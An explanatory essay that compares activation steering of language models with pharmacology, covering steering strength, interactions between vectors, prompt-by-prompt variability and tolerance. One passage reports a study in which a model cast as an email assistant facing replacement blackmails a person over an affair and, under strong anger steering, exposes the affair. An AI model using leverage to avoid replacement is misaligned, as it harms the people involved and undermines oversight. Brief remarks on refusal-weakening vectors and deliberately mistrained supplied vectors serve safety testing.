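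The strengths also transferred unevenly to free text. Steering changed sycophancy as intended. On a scale from 0 to 4, a language model rated the sycophancy of answers at 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. But steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51, and steering hallucination in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08, although one direction was supposed to reduce it. These scores came from 24 prompts per behaviour, and Raj hadn't checked the ratings against human ones. Even so, a strength tuned on multiple-choice questions needs testing again on the kind of text the model will write.

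Raj's method may also miss better settings. He chose the layer before measuring any loss of ability, so he couldn't find one that changed behaviour slightly less but damaged the model much less.

### Whether larger models have a narrower range

Raj's models were all about the same size. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compared Gemma 3 models of several sizes by trying to make them call a falcon an owl. At each strength, the test measured how often the model said "owl" and how many of five simple Python questions it still answered correctly. The usable range, meaning the strengths that produced the wrong answer without ruining the code, narrowed as the models grew and vanished in the largest ones. The three smaller models showed the same trend on two further questions, one about geography and one about planets.

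If that trend were general, simple steering vectors would eventually stop working, because any push strong enough to change a model would also break it. The evidence is thin, though. With five coding questions, one mistake moves the score by 20 percentage points, so the edge of the range is only roughly known. The author also acknowledged that the trouble might partly be a lack of skill at steering, in addition to the difficulty of planting a false fact. The difference between model sizes was the more worrying result, and the author presented it as a warning sign that needed better experiments.

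Other results are mixed. A commenter who steered Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion weights by a different method saw no clear limit as size increased. In the study by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, two of the three 27-billion-weight Gemma models hardly responded to steering, but a 30-billion-weight Qwen model responded as strongly as an 8-billion-weight one. All of these models are much smaller than the largest now in use. A vector moved to a larger model may have no working range of strengths there, so the range should be measured again.

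### A procedure for choosing and confirming a strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) says that steering strength is still chosen largely by rules of thumb. It proposes first finding an upper limit, then choosing the strength below it that expresses the concept most strongly without raising cross-entropy too far. The procedure below also separates choosing a strength from confirming it, as Raj does.

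1. Before running anything, write down how large an effect is needed and how much loss is acceptable on each test. Include tasks with long answers, such as mathematics, as well as the refusal tests. Make the tests large enough to detect the losses that matter.
2. Rescale the vector to length 1 and measure the average length of the residual stream at the chosen layer on typical prompts. Express each strength as a fraction of that length. Start with steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1, then use smaller steps where the behaviour changes fastest. If damage is the main problem, repeat this at neighbouring layers.
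3. At each strength, measure the target behaviour, the losses, looping, reply length and cross-entropy on one set of prompts. Do the same with a few random vectors, and measure their damage as well as their effect on the target behaviour.
4. Choose the lowest strength that achieves the needed effect within every limit. Raj chose the strongest effect that the limits allowed, which is useful for comparing vectors. For someone using the model, more strength than the task needs only adds risk, like haloperidol above 6 mg. Check the next step up too. If the model loops there, the margin is too thin.
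5. Fix the vector, the layer and the strength, and test them on prompts that played no part in the choice. Some should resemble the first set and others should come from new subjects. When Raj made sycophancy vectors from questions on one subject and tested them on another, the typical vector kept less than half its effect.
6. If the strength fails, don't try the next one on the same held-out prompts. With enough attempts, one will pass by luck. Go back to the first set, choose again, and confirm the new choice on fresh prompts.

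The search should always include a strength of zero, which means no steering. Under Raj's 1-point limit, zero was the best strength in 32 of the 56 cases. People who need a limit that strict may have to change the behaviour some other way.

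## Strengths and combinations that produce a different effect

Choosing a strength within the usable range is simplest when more strength gives more of the same effect, as with many drugs at ordinary doses. But raising the dose can also reverse an effect or produce a different one. A drug that improves memory at a low dose can impair it at a higher dose, and a sleeping pill can act as an antidepressant at a higher dose. Researchers have found steering vectors whose effects change with strength in similar ways, and vectors that have unexpected effects when added together.

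### Too much dopamine for working memory

Working memory holds information for a few seconds, long enough to dial a number someone has just read out. It depends partly on dopamine acting on D1 receptors in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. It works best when these receptors are moderately stimulated, so a graph of performance against stimulation looks like an upside-down U. A drug that blocks the receptors impairs working memory, and *The Signaling and Pharmacology of the Dopamine D1 Receptor* cites experiments in which infusing an agonist, a drug that activates them, into the prefrontal cortex impaired it too. According to *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates*, ageing can leave D1 stimulation too low and stress can push it too high.

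Yang, Kocher and colleagues (2022), in *Dose-Dependent Regulation on Prefrontal Neuronal Working Memory by Dopamine D1 Agonists*, looked for this curve in individual neurons. They implanted electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of six rats and trained them in a T-shaped maze. To get food, a rat had to turn the opposite way from its previous turn, which it had to remember through a five-second delay. Before each session the rat received an inactive solution or one of two D1 agonists, at 1, 10, 100 or 10,000 nanomoles per kilogram. For each neuron, the researchers measured how well its firing rate distinguished wrong turns from correct ones:

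$$d' = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{error}} - \text{mean}_{\text{correct}}}{\sqrt{(\text{sd}_{\text{error}}^2 + \text{sd}_{\text{correct}}^2)/2}}$$

If a neuron averages 12 spikes a second around wrong turns and 9 around correct ones, with a standard deviation of 3 for both, then $d'$ is 1. The further $d'$ is from zero, the more clearly the neuron's firing rate distinguishes wrong turns from correct ones.

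Both drugs had an inverted-U dose response. In one neuron, the agonist 2-methyldihydrexidine strengthened the signal most at 1 nanomole per kilogram and did worst at 10. The other agonist, CY208,243, did best at 100 and worst at 10,000.

The researchers recorded 314 neurons, but only one rat completed all eight combinations of drug and dose, so the 68 neurons tested at every dose all came from that rat. They also picked the best and worst of four doses separately for each neuron, and the results at those doses would differ by chance even if dose had no effect. Studies of behaviour give stronger evidence for the inverted U. The review *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility* reports that rats were worse at remembering which arms of a maze still held food after either a D1 blocker or a D1 agonist. It also argues that other functions of the prefrontal cortex follow curves of different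 shapes.

Recordings from monkeys suggest why too much stimulation does harm. A prefrontal neuron can help store a location by firing more for one direction than for others. A low dose of a D1 agonist increases that difference, while a high dose changes firing for every direction and reduces the difference.

A very large steering vector also blurs signals by crowding out the rest of the residual stream. At the highest steering strengths in *Genesis Steering*, Tülu-3-8B answered fewer harmful requests, but most of its answers were looping by then. The rats could still run the maze at their highest dose, so a reversal in a steered model is comparable to theirs only if the text stays coherent. The Llama 2 sycophancy vector may be an example of such a reversal. It slightly lowered the multiple-choice scores whether it was added or subtracted, though three points are too few to establish a curve.

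### Drugs that do something else at a higher dose

Doxepin is an antidepressant, usually taken at 75 to 300 mg a day, but American doctors also prescribe it at 3 or 6 mg for insomnia. At these low doses it mainly blocks the histamine H1 receptor, and histamine helps keep people awake. Doxepin binds roughly a hundred times more tightly to H1 than to the transporter that clears the neurotransmitter noradrenaline from the gap between cells. Blocking that transporter is probably part of how doxepin treats depression, and doing so takes a much higher dose.

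The occupancy formula from the previous section shows how the two effects separate. Suppose doxepin occupies half the H1 receptors at a concentration of 1 and half the transporters at 100.

| Concentration | H1 receptors occupied | Noradrenaline transporters occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 500 | 99.8% | 83% |

Most of the change above a concentration of 5 happens at the transporter. Similarly, low doses of quetiapine mainly make people sleepy, and the higher doses used for psychosis also block dopamine D2 receptors. Neither drug loses its first effect when the second appears, so antidepressant doses of doxepin still cause drowsiness. A pharmacologist who knows the affinities can roughly predict which effect will come first.

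Nobody has a comparable list for a steering vector. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, steered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors for emotions. In one test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an affair it could use for blackmail. Without steering, it used blackmail 22% of the time. Moderate steering with the anger vector raised that rate. Under stronger steering, the model instead revealed the affair publicly, which destroyed its leverage.

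A tester who counted only blackmail would have seen it rise and then fall as the vector got stronger, and might have judged the stronger vector safer. The LessWrong post *does gpt 2 have a fear direction* describes a flip to something "qualitatively different than anger", but exposing the affair seems at least as angry as threatening to expose it. A simpler reading is that the anger kept growing until the model stopped acting strategically.

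### One direction that steers for four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, deliberately produced a much sharper change. He tested two assumptions that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024. The first, "intensity as scaling", is that a longer vector means more of the same feature, so a clear reference to Monday would add more of the Monday direction than an ambiguous one. The second, "composition as addition", is that features combine by adding their vectors, so the model would represent informal feedback as the sum of a vector for feedback and one for informality.

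In his first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction that would steer a language model for a different task at each of four strengths. One task was to make answers negative in tone, as judged by another language model. The training rewarded the wanted answers and penalised other changes in the model's predictions. Each strength steered the model only for its own task, so strength determined which behaviour the direction produced, not just how intense it was.

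In the second experiment, he trained two vectors, each of which steered the model toward a different task. When he added them, the sum steered the model toward a third, unrelated task. If their effects had added, the model should have performed a mixture of the first two tasks.

Doxepin's effects accumulate as the dose rises, whereas in Hewitt's first experiment each strength gave one effect without the others. Thresholds inside a model can produce this. Suppose three units in a feedforward step receive the steering strength $\alpha$ and pass on only the part above 1, 2 and 3. A later layer then combines their outputs:

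$$r(\alpha) = \max(0, \alpha - 1) - 2\max(0, \alpha - 2) + \max(0, \alpha - 3)$$

The response is 0 at a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and returns to 0 at 3 and above. A large model has enough units to respond in many such bands of strength, and gradient descent can search for a direction that passes through several useful bands.

A similar toy model shows how adding two vectors can produce a behaviour that neither produces alone. Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts of the two vectors, and let the strengths of three behaviours be $\max(0, a - b)$, $\max(0, b - a)$ and $\max(0, a + b - 1)$. One unit of the first vector alone produces only the first behaviour, and one unit of the second alone produces only the second. One unit of each together produces only the third. Hewitt's models may have produced such effects in another way.

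### Whether trained vectors are a fair test

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural because he optimised them to behave strangely, while a vector made by averaging activations, or taken from a sparse autoencoder, might correspond to something the model uses. Hewitt anticipates this but sees no reason to call those vectors more natural, since an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is an odd object too. Vectors trained by gradient descent also steer better and preserve more of the text's quality. He allows that a precise definition of naturalness may exist, but asks anyone who relies on the distinction to provide one and show that it excludes his examples.

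Hewitt's experiments are a good answer to the claim that directions simply are concepts. But he searched for these effects, so the experiments show that they exist but give little evidence of how often ordinary vectors produce them. He also grants that some directions may be truly linear.

The 67-behaviour study is better evidence about ordinary use, and it found responses close to linear within its calibrated ranges. This is compatible with Hewitt's result. In the threshold example, the response is exactly linear between strengths of 1 and 2, so someone who tested only that range could not tell that the effect vanishes at 3. The study also used averaged vectors, whereas Hewitt trained his for several strengths at once. Near-linearity justifies estimating an averaged vector's effect between two nearby tested strengths, but not beyond them.

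Trained vectors deserve more caution because they are also among the most effective. CAST, for instance, protected refusals less well at strengths far above the one used in its training. A vector from an outside supplier poses a further risk, because someone could have trained it to behave well at the advertised strength and badly at another.

A single number for steering strength may also hide part of what changes. The LessWrong post *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* argues for using two numbers, the angle by which steering turns the residual stream and the stream's resulting length. In the earlier example of a stream of length 10 and a perpendicular vector, a push of length 10 turns the stream by 45 degrees and stretches it to 14.1, while a push of length 20 turns it by 63 degrees and stretches it to 22.4. The post finds that the angle carries most of the information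 about concepts but that length also matters. When an odd effect appears at high strength, a researcher can rescale the steered stream to its original length and rerun the test. If the effect persists, the turn alone is enough to cause it.

### What it means for two effects to add up

Two interventions are additive if their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is the difference between the measured result and that prediction:

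$$I = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B + E_0$$

Here $E_0$ is the score with neither intervention, $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the scores with A alone and B alone, and $E_{AB}$ is the score with both. Suppose a model scores 2.0 for politeness without steering, 2.5 with vector A and 2.3 with vector B. If the effects were additive, the score with both would be 2.8. If it is actually 2.2, the interaction is −0.6.

An interaction isn't always a sign of danger. If two drugs compete for the same receptor and each alone would occupy half the receptors, together they occupy two thirds, rather than the 100% that a simple sum predicts. For such drugs, pharmacologists often compare the combined effect with what they would expect if the second drug were an extra dose of the first.

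Some combinations are far more harmful than either drug alone. Fluoxetine and similar antidepressants block the transporter that takes serotonin back into the cell that released it. Monoamine oxidase inhibitors, an older group of antidepressants, block an enzyme that breaks serotonin down. A patient on one of these drugs still has the other way of clearing serotonin. With both drugs, serotonin can build up enough to cause serotonin syndrome, which involves agitation, fever and rigid or jerking muscles and can be fatal. Fluoxetine leaves the body slowly, so doctors wait about five weeks after a patient stops taking it before starting a monoamine oxidase inhibitor.

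Steering could in principle fail in the same way. Some researchers have found several independent directions that control refusal. If either of two such directions were enough to make a model refuse, a vector that disabled only one would seem harmless. The model would stop refusing only when both were disabled, so testing each vector separately would miss the problem.

*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) warned that combining vectors for, say, truthfulness and love into one vector would probably weaken both. Adding them at different places in the model avoids merging them, but the paper cautioned that they might interact instead.

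### Steering several values and correcting for overlap

People who ask the same question may want different things from the answer. An economist asking about nuclear power may want to know its costs, while a campaigner may want to know how it affects poor communities. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, built vectors for four values in discussions of climate: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. They wanted to adjust each value without changing the others.

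The vectors overlapped heavily in Llama-3.1-8B, with cosine similarities between 0.70 and 0.85 for vectors made by averaging and two related methods. If two vectors of length 1, $d_1$ and $d_2$, have a similarity of 0.8, adding one unit of $d_1$ also adds 0.8 units along $d_2$. A higher strength doesn't separate the two, because it increases both amounts in proportion.

Pan and colleagues' correction subtracts some of the second vector. They put all the similarities in a matrix $G$ and calculate the strengths from the requested emphases $w$:

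$$\alpha = G^{-1}w$$

In the example, requesting one unit of the first value and none of the second gives strengths of 2.78 and −2.22. Apart from rounding, the push along $d_1$ is 2.78 − 0.8 × 2.22 = 1, and the push along $d_2$ is −2.22 + 0.8 × 2.78 = 0. But the combined push has a length of 1.67, compared with 1 for getting the same amount of $d_1$ by pushing along $d_1$ alone, so it disturbs the model more. If the similarity were 0.95 instead of 0.8, the length would be 3.2.

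The correction was tested in Llama-3.2-3B on 200 questions, usually with one value requested at a time. Another language model judged whether the steered or the unsteered answer emphasised each value more. A score of 50% means no change on average. The net effect is the score for the requested value minus the average score for the other three. The correction raised the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points.

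Most of that gain came from lower scores for the values nobody had requested, which fell on average from 49.4% to 42.9%. The score for the requested value rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%. Before the correction, the other values had barely moved on average, although rises and falls may have cancelled out. After it, the steered answers emphasised them less than unsteered answers did. This counts as an improvement in the net effect, but a user who asked for more attention to social justice may not want less attention to cost.

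| Requested value | Score for that value | Average score for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.0% | 48.8% |
| Technology and economics | 53.0% | 39.6% |
| Social justice | 60.5% | 37.2% |
| Future generations | 48.8% | 46.0% |

Steering towards future generations failed to increase the emphasis on them, but the net effect was positive because the other values fell further. One of Pan and colleagues' examples shows how the correction can remove useful material. When someone asked how to get a landlord to improve the insulation, the answer steered towards accuracy without the correction mentioned cost savings. The corrected answer told the tenant to take photographs and measure the insulation, though a tenant might have wanted both. The rating for accuracy rose from 3 to 5 out of 5 with the correction, and the rating for economics fell from 3 to 0.

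The correction still did better than the alternatives that used vectors alone. Putting each value's vector at a different layer gave a net effect of only 1.5 points. When the researchers expanded the set to 8 and 10 values, uncorrected steering had a net effect of about −3.5 points, so the other values gained more than the requested one. The correction raised the net effect to 9.0 points with 8 values and 6.7 with 10. It helped less in Llama-3.1-8B, where it raised the net effect for averaged vectors from 1.0 to 3.4 points. In the smaller model, a written instruction scored 16.9 points, not clearly different from corrected steering, and using both scored 27.7.

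Pan and colleagues suggest that someone steering for one purpose could also include vectors for anything they want to protect, and let the correction remove the overlap. This may help, but removing the refusal direction from other vectors prevented only a small part of the damage to refusals. The correction is exact where the vector enters the model, but later layers can still respond in unexpected ways, as they did to the sum of Hewitt's two vectors.

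### Choosing which strengths and combinations to test

If testers will offer only a few strengths, they should test all of them. For a continuous control, they should test both ends, zero, and enough points between them to show where behaviour changes quickly. An averaged vector needs fewer points if its effects change almost linearly between neighbouring ones. A vector trained by gradient descent is safer with one fixed strength, and testers should test it exactly as users will receive it.

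They should plot the scores before fitting a line. At strengths from −2 to 2, scores of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 give a slope of zero, even though the behaviour changes a great deal. They should also read answers at each strength without deciding beforehand what to count, because a new behaviour, such as the public exposure of the affair, may not appear in the scores.

If vectors will run together, testers need to try them together, at the strengths users will get. The test should include any vector the developer leaves on permanently and any standing written instruction. To measure how two vectors interact, testers need four versions of the model: unsteered, steered with each vector alone, and steered with both. They should run the refusal tests on the combination even if each vector passed alone.

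The combined push may also be too large. Two vectors that are each 0.3 times as long as the residual stream add up to 0.42 times its length if they are perpendicular, but 0.57 times if their cosine similarity is 0.8.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten vectors make 45 pairs, and with three strengths for each vector there are 405 combinations of two vectors to test. A developer can instead offer a short list of tested combinations and have the software block the rest. Testers who must choose among pairs should start with vectors that affect the same behaviour, overlap strongly or each weaken refusals on their own. Low overlap does not justify letting users combine an untested pair.

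## Why the same intervention works on some prompts and models and not on others

Most steering results so far are averages over many prompts. Suppose a vector raises a model's honesty score by 2 points on two prompts and lowers it by 1 point on a third. The average gain is 1 point, the same as for a vector that raises the score by 1 point on every prompt, so the average doesn't show that the first vector made one answer less honest. Drug trials have the same problem, since a drug that helps on average may do nothing for some patients and make a few worse.

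### Different drug levels and different responses

Patients can respond differently to the same dose because it leaves different amounts of the drug in their blood. People inherit different versions of the gene for CYP2D6, a liver enzyme that breaks down many psychiatric drugs. Roughly 5 to 10% of people of European descent have no working version and clear these drugs slowly. Others carry extra copies of the gene and may clear a drug so fast that an ordinary dose does little. On the same dose of aripiprazole, slow metabolisers have about 60% more exposure to the drug and its active breakdown product, and their recommended dose on the US label is half the usual one. Some other medicines, such as fluoxetine, block CYP2D6, so adding one can make a normal metaboliser resemble a slow one.

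Other patients respond differently at the same drug level. In PET studies, some patients remained psychotic even though their medication occupied as many D2 receptors as it did in patients who improved. One likely reason is that their illness doesn't involve the excess dopamine production seen in many other patients, so blocking dopamine doesn't address it. Adjusting the dose can correct a difference in drug level, but it won't help someone whose symptoms have another cause.

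Benzodiazepines, such as diazepam and midazolam, normally calm people, but some patients have a paradoxical reaction and become agitated, talkative or aggressive. The usual estimate is under 1% of patients, and the risk seems higher in children, older people and those with a history of alcohol misuse. Nobody is sure why it happens, but one suggestion is that the drug weakens the brain's restraint on behaviour before it causes sleep. Flumazenil, which blocks the site where benzodiazepines bind, can stop the agitation, so the reaction probably comes from the drug acting on its normal target.

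It is hard to prove that a sedative made a particular patient agitated, because the patient might have become agitated without it. To find out, researchers would have to give the same person the drug and a placebo several times each. They can test a language model more easily by running the same prompt with and without the steering vector and comparing the results.

### How often steering backfires

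Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study this variation prompt by prompt. They tested averaged vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question they took the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers:

$$m = z_{+} - z_{-}$$

Here $z_{+}$ is the score of the answer that shows the behaviour, and $z_{-}$ is the score of the other answer. If steering lowers the gap $z_{+} - z_{-}$ from 1.0 to 0.4, it has shifted the scores in the wrong direction, even though the intended answer still scores higher.

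On some sets of questions, most of the intervention's effects clustered around a single value. On others they fell into two groups, sometimes with one group opposite to the intended direction. On several sets, the intervention had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the questions.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter marked the intended answer, but that didn't make steering work equally well for both letters. Steering towards corrigibility worked better when the intended answer was B, and steering towards self-awareness worked better when it was A.

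Braun ran a similar test on 36 of these question sets in Llama 2 7B, with 500 test questions per set and a steering strength of 1. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. A vector with no consistent effect would move the model the wrong way on about half of the questions, so in the worst sets steering did no better than chance.

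These figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that steering is far less reliable than sedatives. Doctors record a paradoxical reaction only when they can see it, whereas even a tiny fall in $m$ counts as a wrong-way shift. Many of those shifts may be too small to change the model's answer.

Results for free text are harder to interpret. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered the sentiment of news summaries. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average for a Llama model with 1 billion weights rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at a strength of 1. The standard deviation was about 0.5 in both cases, so many steered summaries must still have been negative. The articles themselves differ in tone, so one would have to compare the steered and unsteered summaries of each article to tell whether steering failed on these.

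### Predicting an unreliable vector

Braun found that steering tends to be less reliable when the differences between the paired activations used to make the vector point in dissimilar directions. These differences partly cancel when averaged, so the vector represents them less well.

Suppose two pairs give the differences (4, 3) and (4, −3). Both have length 5, and their average, (4, 0), has length 4. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the average. Now suppose the differences are (1.4, 4.8) and (1.4, −4.8). They also have length 5, but their average has length 1.4, and each has a cosine similarity of only 0.28 with it. Steering along that average captures little of either difference.

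Question sets with higher average cosine similarity had larger steering effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction. In the sets that steered best, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, while in the sets that steered worst, they were more than four times as long. If all the differences in a set had equal length, these ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities of about 0.5 for the best sets and below 0.25 for the worst.

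Cancellation also shortens the steering vector, which then pushes the model less at a strength of 1. That could explain some of the smaller average effects, but not why more questions moved the wrong way.

The second sign was how well the two kinds of example separated along the steering vector. Braun measured this separation with $d'$, which Yang and colleagues also used for the rats' neurons. A higher $d'$ also went with larger effects and fewer wrong-way shifts. When the two groups overlap, a fixed push that moves one example into the other group may leave another example in its original group.

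More examples wouldn't have solved the problem, since about 150 pairs were enough to give a stable vector for most question sets. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the example prompts, some with instructions or demonstrations of the behaviour, but 29% to 43% of questions still moved the wrong way, depending on the method. The vectors pointed in quite different directions but mostly succeeded on the same question sets, so Braun attributed the unreliability to how the model represents the behaviour. On individual questions, though, their effects agreed much less and were sometimes negatively correlated. A question that one vector moves the wrong way may therefore move the right way with another vector for the same behaviour.

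Braun studied one old model, but Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a similar relation in six newer ones, with 3 to 14 billion weights. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{s_{+}^2 + s_{-}^2}$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $s_{+}^2$ and $s_{-}^2$ are the total variances of the activations with and without the behaviour. Across 38 sets of multiple-choice questions and many layers, its correlation with the average steering effect was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. Some of this may arise because a longer vector raises the ratio and also pushes harder. The study predicted average effects, so a high ratio doesn't rule out a minority of prompts that move backwards.

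In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) suggest that a small part of the vector causes the reversals. They looked for directions in which a slight change to the vector has a large effect on the model's first word, and argue that such effects vary erratically between prompts. These "sharp" directions held 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Steering with that part alone moved 53% to 100% of inputs the wrong way in 36 combinations of model, task and layer. Removing it improved free-text steering in all 25 comparisons.

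The correction looks useful, but the explanation is less certain. A direction that moves 100% of inputs backwards is consistent rather than erratic. The original averaged vector also pointed the wrong way at most layers on three of the four tasks. And as written, the paper's formula counts an input as reversed whenever the steered model scores the unwanted word higher, even if it would have done so without steering.

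### Some behaviours and models respond better

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers with three small models, using the same 50 prompts for each of 150 concepts. An answer counted as a success if it expressed the concept and still answered the prompt. The range of steering strengths that worked depended more on the concept than on the prompt. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were the hardest to produce, with success rates of 7% to 15%, compared with 13% to 30% for behaviours such as asking a clarifying question. These rates are low partly because they average over strengths that were too weak or too strong.

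Fan and colleagues could often predict the outcome of steering after a few tokens by comparing the activations with and without it. On concepts it wasn't trained on, their predictor scored about 0.7 out of 1 at distinguishing too little steering, successful steering and too much. Software could use such a predictor to choose a steering strength for each prompt. But the "too little" label covers any coherent answer that lacks the concept, so it doesn't separate prompts where the vector has no effect from those where it has the opposite effect.

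Tan and colleagues found that question sets that steered well in Llama 2 tended to steer well in Qwen too, with a correlation of 0.77. That still leaves room for large differences between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa, a method that favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, without adding a vector. On a truthfulness test, DoLa raised the score of the first Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.52, lowered that of Qwen 2 72B from 0.63 to 0.46, and barely changed the scores of six of the other eight models. The original DoLa results covered only the first Llama family.

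### Before and after fine-tuning

A pretrained model has learned only to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, and this can change how it responds to steering.

In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered pretrained and fine-tuned models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones.

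An overall score can hide this failure. Suppose that of 100 completions, 40 are stereotypical, 40 contradict the stereotype and 20 are unrelated to it. If steering turns 15 of the unrelated completions into ones that contradict the stereotype, the stereotypical share of the relevant completions falls from 50% to 42%. The model appears less biased, although it still produces 40 stereotypical completions.

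Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so that steering meant to change one behaviour also affects others. Researchers could test this hypothesis by measuring how spread out the activations are at successive stages of one model's training and checking whether steering becomes less precise as the spread shrinks.

Pretrained models aren't always easier to steer. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) steered honesty at several stages in the training of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The pretrained version didn't respond, possibly because it couldn't follow the test's instructions. In the branch trained as an ordinary assistant, the steering score fell from 1.8 to 0.3. In the branch trained to reason at length, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2, then rose to 6.4. These effects were small, and the steering method differed from the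 usual averaging, but they suggest that a vector may not keep working after the model is updated.

Safety training can also make one kind of steering less effective while others still work. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, the sentiment of summaries by an 8-billion-parameter Llama changed steadily with steering strength, but their toxicity hardly rose at strengths below 2, and by then the text was becoming incoherent. Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones, whereas in the falcon test the range of usable strengths narrowed as models got larger.

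### Which causes of variation correspond

Steering has no close counterpart to the enzyme CYP2D6, because the software adds exactly the chosen vector and nothing breaks it down. Differences in the size of the activations may partly explain why one of Fan and colleagues' two methods needed less than a twentieth of the strength in Llama that it needed in the other two models. Rescaling the vector can correct for these differences, without the genetic or blood tests a doctor would need to adjust a drug's dose.

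The comparison between drugs and steering works much better for differences in the starting state. A patient whose psychosis doesn't depend on excess dopamine gains little from a D2 blocker, and a person whose D1 receptors are already well stimulated may do worse on an agonist. Each prompt also puts a model into a different state before steering, so later layers may respond differently to the same vector. Tan and colleagues found that vectors carried over better to new instructions when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the original and new instructions. The correlations between the difference in behaviour and how well steering carried over were weak, at −0.26 and −0.46. They are still a concern because people often steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

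Paradoxical drug reactions, such as a sedative causing agitation, are a looser match for steering that backfires. Both are effects in the wrong direction, but the leading explanation for the steering failures is that steering uses one average vector in place of several different directions. Nothing suggests that sedatives fail this way.

### What to report besides the average

Testers should report the share of prompts that moved the wrong way and, separately, the share that moved far enough to matter, using a threshold chosen in advance. It is also useful to report how many answers changed from right to wrong and the average change among the worst-affected tenth of prompts. If 33% of prompts move the wrong way, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 500 prompts and about 19 with 24.

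A histogram of the changes shows whether the prompts form two groups. If they do, testers should look for what distinguishes the groups, such as the subject, the language, the answer format or the model's unsteered score. When a test uses sampled text, testers should generate several answers to each prompt with and without steering, because a single pair can differ by chance.

Directional agreement and $d'$ come from activations the developer has already recorded, so reporting them takes almost no extra work. A low value is a reason to try different examples or another method, but a high value doesn't replace the prompt-by-prompt test. Results for each model and training stage belong in separate rows, with unrelated outputs counted as their own category.

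## Whether the effect wears off during continued use

Most of the steering tests described so far ended after one answer, but a user may talk to a steered model for dozens of turns. Drugs often act differently after weeks of use than after a single dose. The best-known change is tolerance, a weaker response to the same dose after repeated or continuous exposure. Opioids such as morphine and fentanyl cause it.

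### How opioid tolerance develops

Opioids relieve pain mainly by activating the μ-opioid receptor. According to *Neurobiological Pathways Underlying Opioid Addiction and Overdose* (Duric, Williams and Schiefer, 2026), the active receptor switches on a G-protein, a messenger inside the cell. The G-protein lowers the production of a signalling molecule called cAMP, opens potassium channels and closes calcium channels, so the neuron becomes less active and releases less neurotransmitter.

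If the activation continues, the cell starts to counteract it. Enzymes attach phosphate groups to the receptor's tail, and a protein called β-arrestin binds there and limits the receptor's contact with G-proteins. The drug still binds, but the receptor passes on less of a signal, which is called desensitisation. The cell may then pull receptors in from its surface, which is called internalisation. It returns some of them to the surface and breaks down others. If it breaks receptors down faster than it replaces them, the number available falls, which is called downregulation.

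The occupancy formula given earlier shows why a patient might then need much more of the drug. Suppose pain relief requires 50 occupied receptors and the cell starts with 100. The dose $D_{50}$, which occupies half of them, is enough. If only 60 receptors remain, the drug must occupy 83% of them, which takes five times that dose. With fewer than 50 receptors, no dose would work. Real cells often have more receptors than they need, so they can lose some before the effect weakens.

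During long exposure, cells also compensate further along the pathway by strengthening the cAMP signalling that the opioid suppresses. This offsets part of the drug's effect and leaves some neurons overactive when the drug is stopped. The compensation probably matters a great deal for morphine tolerance. Morphine causes much less β-arrestin binding and receptor internalisation than fentanyl, yet patients become tolerant to it too, so a loss of surface receptors can't be the whole explanation.

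### When adaptation produces the benefit

Adaptation can also make a drug work better. Fluoxetine and similar antidepressants raise serotonin soon after the first dose by blocking its transporter, but patients wait four to six weeks for relief. *Computational Model of Antidepressant Response Heterogeneity as Multi-pathway Neuroadaptation* (Camacho and Anastasio, 2017) gives the usual explanation, which rests mainly on experiments in rats. The extra serotonin activates 5-HT1A receptors on the cells that release it, which makes those cells fire less. Over time the receptors desensitise and firing returns to normal while the drug is still blocking the transporter. Serotonin then climbs to more than four times its original level.

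Camacho and Anastasio also used a simulation to explore why the same drug helps some patients and not others. In their model, 11 kinds of receptor could each become stronger or weaker, one small step at a time, until brain activity returned towards its level before the drug. A million random sequences of these steps led to many different end states. Activity had recovered about equally well in many of them, but only some also had the raised serotonin, noradrenaline or dopamine associated with relief. The simulation shows how two people could adapt equally well to a drug and only one of them benefit, though it can't show that patients differ for this reason.

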